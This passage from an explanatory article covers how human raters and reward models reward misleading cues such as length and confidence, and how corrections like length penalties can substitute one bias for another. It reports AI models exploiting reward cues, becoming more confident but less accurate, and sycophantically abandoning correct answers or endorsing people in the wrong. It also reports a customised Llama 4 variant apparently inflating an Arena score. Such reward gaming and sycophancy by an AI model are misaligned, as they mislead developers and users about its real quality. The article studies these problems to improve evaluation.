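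It is also unclear how much Meta used human ratings to produce the experimental version. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta described this version as chat-optimised and one of several it was trying out, and denied training Llama 4 on benchmarks. If Meta chose the version based on its votes, that would be best-of-*N* selection applied to whole models instead of answers.

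Arena's rules hadn't specifically prohibited customised models. The score of 1417 was most likely to mislead developers who took it as a measure of the model they could download.

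## What reduces reliance on misleading cues?

A remedy can change the cues raters see, the weights they give those cues, how consistently they apply the weights, or the model that a developer fits to the ratings. The right choice depends on what causes the errors. For example, teaching raters better weights won't help much if nothing they can see indicates whether an answer is correct, and giving them better evidence won't help if they judge answers by length anyway.

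### Showing raters better cues

Quotations from sources are usually a better sign of truth than length or tone, and an AI system can collect them for the rater. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by having crowdworkers judge whether sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker divided each sentence into claims, searched the web, chose quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

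The fact-checker alone matched the human reference labels on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it matched only 60.5% of the labels, while the crowdworkers' majority verdicts matched 71.3%.

The researchers then showed different groups of crowdworkers different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 difficult sentences, search results with quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, and no other version clearly helped. The quotations improved accuracy where the fact-checker's verdict was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3% without help) and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5%).

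Adding the AI fact-checker's claim-by-claim reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Checking an answer claim by claim may still be a good method, but in this experiment the AI did the checking, so raters could adopt its conclusions without examining the claims themselves.

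The best overall results came from accepting the fact-checker's confident verdicts and leaving the rest to a majority vote of crowdworkers. This gave 89.3% accuracy when the crowdworkers were unassisted and 91.3% when they saw quotations. Some of the gain may come from practice, because the ratings with quotations were collected later from the same pool of people. In a still later round, combined accuracy with unassisted crowdworkers was 90.3%.

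Another approach is to show people arguments for both sides. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They answered alone, questioned a GPT-3.5 chatbot, then answered again. They knew the chatbot was usually right, and it was right on three of each person's four questions.

People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the chatbot's answer. Those who first read AI-written arguments for both answers scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did better than the others on the questions the chatbot got wrong, but this result was exploratory.

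In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people checked longer AI answers by doing research online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, whether or not an AI had guided their research.

AI assistance can also introduce errors that raters miss. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos and caught only 44% of the errors planted by the researchers, while objecting to 10% of the correct ratings. However, they seldom copied the AI, and they revised their own ratings in only about a fifth of cases.

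The 410 crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) were easier to influence. They labelled material that often had no single right label. AI suggestions didn't make them faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to evaluate the model, its F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels. A developer could easily mistake this increase for evidence that the model agrees with people.

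Having people judge critiques instead of answers has shown modest promise. In one test on school mathematics in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people were right 53% of the time when they critiqued an AI's answers and 56% when they critiqued critiques. The AI's original answers were right 46% of the time.

### Teaching raters which cues to trust

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback gives the right answer after each judgment. Cognitive feedback describes how much weight a person gives each cue, for instance that they weight length twice as heavily as evidence. Task information describes how the cues relate to the quality being judged, for instance that longer answers in this set are no more accurate than shorter ones.

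Task information, which shows how cues relate to the outcome, appears to help most. In *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, 1992), 133 students predicted how many games baseball teams would win. A week later they received feedback and repeated the task. Students given task information did better than those who got no feedback. Students who learned only how much weight they had given each cue did not, and adding that information to task information brought no further benefit. *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (Balzer, Hammer and colleagues, 1994) found similar results among 323 students, and presenting the feedback as numbers or graphs made little difference.

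Karelaia and Hogarth found a similar pattern across many experiments. Their measure of improvement, the change in *G*·*R*ₛ (the product of matching and consistency), averaged 0.35 with task information and 0.28 with no feedback. The groups started from different levels, but task information still had a positive effect after they adjusted for this. They reported no such effect on achievement itself and found no evidence that outcome or cognitive feedback helped.

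Before giving raters task information about AI answers, a developer would have to establish which answers in a sample are correct and calculate how well each cue predicts correctness. The developer would also have to update this information for each new model, because cues can stop predicting correctness. There seems to be no comparable experiment with AI answers, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

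Practice may also help. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of crowdworkers, unassisted accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The researchers attribute this to practice, though less accurate raters may also have dropped out. By then, quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, with verdicts and confidence, reduced the odds of a correct judgment on the difficult sentences by about 27%. A developer who tests an assistant only with beginners could therefore keep using it after it has started to make raters less accurate.

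There is less evidence about written instructions. Kapur and colleagues warned all their participants about length, and the participants then preferred informative descriptions to padded ones. Recchia and colleagues also advised all their participants on how to question the chatbot, such as asking for facts before asking for an answer. Neither study had a comparison group without instructions, so neither can show what effect the instructions had.

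Recchia and colleagues tested incentives by telling half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus. This had no detectable effect. But participants could earn the bonus only if an AI that imitated their questioning became more accurate, which is a weaker incentive than payment for correct answers.

### Combining and adjusting ratings

Combining ratings from several people is the simplest way to reduce inconsistency. In the first round of the DeepMind study, taking the majority of five or six ratings raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. Five equally accurate raters with independent errors would have reached about 90%, so the raters must often have misjudged the same sentences.

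Psychometric models, which come from educational testing, adjust for differences between raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use one called the many-facet Rasch model. It predicts the odds that a rater gives a text score *k* instead of the next lower score:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ*ₖ

Here *θ* is the quality of the text, *δ* is how hard it is to score well on the dimension being rated, such as coherence, and *ρ* is the rater's severity. The thresholds *τ*ₖ describe how the rater uses the scale, for example by staying near the middle. If two raters differ only in that one's severity is 0.5 higher, that rater's odds of giving a 6 instead of a 5 are 0.61 times the other's. The model can estimate severity only if the raters' work overlaps, so that it can compare their scores for the same or related texts.

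Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to OpenAI data in which 15 raters had scored news summaries from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, people and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article. Three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters also used the middle of the scale unusually often.

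Adjusting the scores changed the ranking. On raw averages, the T5 model ranked highest among the language models, above the human-written summaries but below the copied opening sentences. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

The new ranking is doubtful. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a severe rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model for each source because they could not estimate a single model for all of them, so the resulting scores may not share a common scale. They describe the analysis as a proof of concept.

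Even a well-fitted model can't correct an error that all raters share. Severity is relative, so if every rater became 0.5 harsher and every summary 0.5 better, the model would predict the same scores. Similarly, if all raters overrate long summaries by 0.5, the model will overestimate their quality by 0.5. A developer could add a term for each rater's response to length to show which raters favour length more than others. But to determine how much weight length deserves, the developer would need an independent measure of quality.

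### Taking length out of the reward

Developers can also leave the ratings alone and change the reward model. The simplest correction is a length penalty:

adjusted reward = original reward − *λ* × (number of tokens / 100)

With *λ* = 4, an answer that is 50 tokens longer needs two extra points of reward to score as well as the shorter one. Another method gives the reward model two outputs, or heads. During training, one head learns the part of the score that correlates with length, and the other learns to predict preferences without depending on length. The developer then uses only the second head to train the language model.

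Such corrections can work well when length is nearly irrelevant and unrelated to other cues. In the earlier best-of-16 example, the raters' weights raised correctness by 0.63 standard deviations out of a possible 1.07. Dropping length from the reward would raise the gain to 1.06.

Removing length as a cue also removes any useful information it carries. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites results from Bu and colleagues (2025), who tested separate heads and training data balanced for length. Both methods made rewards less dependent on length but also less accurate at predicting preferences. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, failures more than doubled.

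### How one bias can replace another

Lamparth and colleagues describe a further problem that starts with the preference data. In the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted vote depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predictions. More importantly, if the confident answers in the data are also the accurate ones, a reward for confidence and a reward for accuracy can explain the votes equally well. Collecting more votes of the same kind won't show which is right. The difference matters once a language model learns to sound confident without being accurate.

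When a developer removes one cue from the reward, training still favours the others. Suppose a reward gives equal weight to length, confidence and accuracy, although only accuracy matters. In the starting model's answers, length has a correlation of −0.3 with confidence, because hedging takes words, and 0.3 with accuracy. Confidence and accuracy are unrelated. If all three are standardised and normally distributed, training with *β* = 1 changes them as follows:

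| Average change, in standard deviations | Original reward | Length removed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Confidence | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| Accuracy | +1.3 | +1.0 |

The correction stops answers from getting longer, but it makes them more confident and less accurate than the original reward would have. If longer answers had instead tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.3), the same correction would have increased the gain in accuracy from 0.7 to 1.0.

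The outcome therefore depends on how the cues are related in the answers of the model being trained. Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction worked if those answers are distributed differently from the starting model's own, as they usually are in reward-model benchmarks. They construct four starting models with the same reward model, correction and test scores. True quality improves in two cases and gets worse in the other two. Even knowing the true quality of every test answer wouldn't help tell these cases apart.

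Benchmarks that only check which answer scores higher also miss changes in scale. Doubling every reward leaves the order of the answers unchanged, but it affects training as much as halving the penalty for differing from the starting model.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend training one model with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then comparing the two models' answers. The table lists the terms they use for the possible results.

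| True quality | Other misleading cues unchanged | Other misleading cues changed |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Substitution here includes any change in another cue, even a decrease. A result can therefore count as substitution even if the model has become less confident, so the label alone doesn't show that training has exploited a new cue.

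### What happened when researchers penalised length

To test the idea, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a public reward model and three strengths of length penalty. They repeated the training four times at each strength.

| | No penalty | *λ* = 4 | *λ* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
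| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objected | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the stronger penalty, the model was wrong more often and slightly more confident. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that it was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without a penalty had caused none of these problems. The changes in how often the model gave in to objections could be due to chance.

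This is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm. The size of the harm is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy at *λ* = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The evidence that confidence replaced length is weaker. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, and Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward came to depend more on confidence. They cite earlier findings that reward models favour confident wording, which makes their explanation plausible. They used only one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

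A penalty on length could also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. But when the models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, the verdict had no clear relation to answer length.

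The researchers also retested two published corrections by having five reward models choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. One correction estimates the typical reward at each length and subtracts it. Across all answers to a set of general prompts, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But answers compete only with others to the same prompt, and among those the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. A developer who checked only the first figure would think the dependence on length had almost disappeared.

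The effects on quality were mostly small. The answers chosen after this correction won between 48% and 51% of comparisons with the original choices. On mathematics questions, accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one reward model and changed by less than a point with the others. The second correction removes a pattern associated with length from the reward model's internal activations. It improved the chosen answers with four of the five reward models, where they won 51% to 54% of comparisons, but with the fifth they won only 46%. These results show that corrections can fail, but they don't show that a new bias replaced the old one, because neither test measured other cues.

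Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve reported better results after training or selection, with no decline in any reported setting, but did not track the other cues closely enough. Some of these corrections may well have succeeded.

### When should a developer suppress a cue?

People may legitimately want answers that are easy to read. If a rating is meant to measure which answer someone would prefer, helpful headings are part of the quality it should measure, and penalising them makes the reward less valid. Style control can separate the effect of presentation from other differences in a ranking, but it doesn't determine whether presentation should count.

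If the aim is correctness, a developer can ask raters to score correctness and readability separately, then decide how much each score should count. Evidence for suppressing a cue should come from answers like those the model will produce in training. An independent check of correctness should show that raters, or the reward model, give the cue more weight than its link to correctness justifies. Experiments that change only the cue should show that it affects the scores of equally correct answers.

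Developers should also test the correction. A model trained with it should give more correct answers than one trained without it, and shouldn't become more sycophantic or more confident without good reason. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing it on at least two starting models. If a full correction makes answers worse, they suggest trying weaker ones. If a weaker correction improves the answers, the full one was too strong. If no weaker correction helps, the cue probably contained useful information, and the developer should leave it in the reward.
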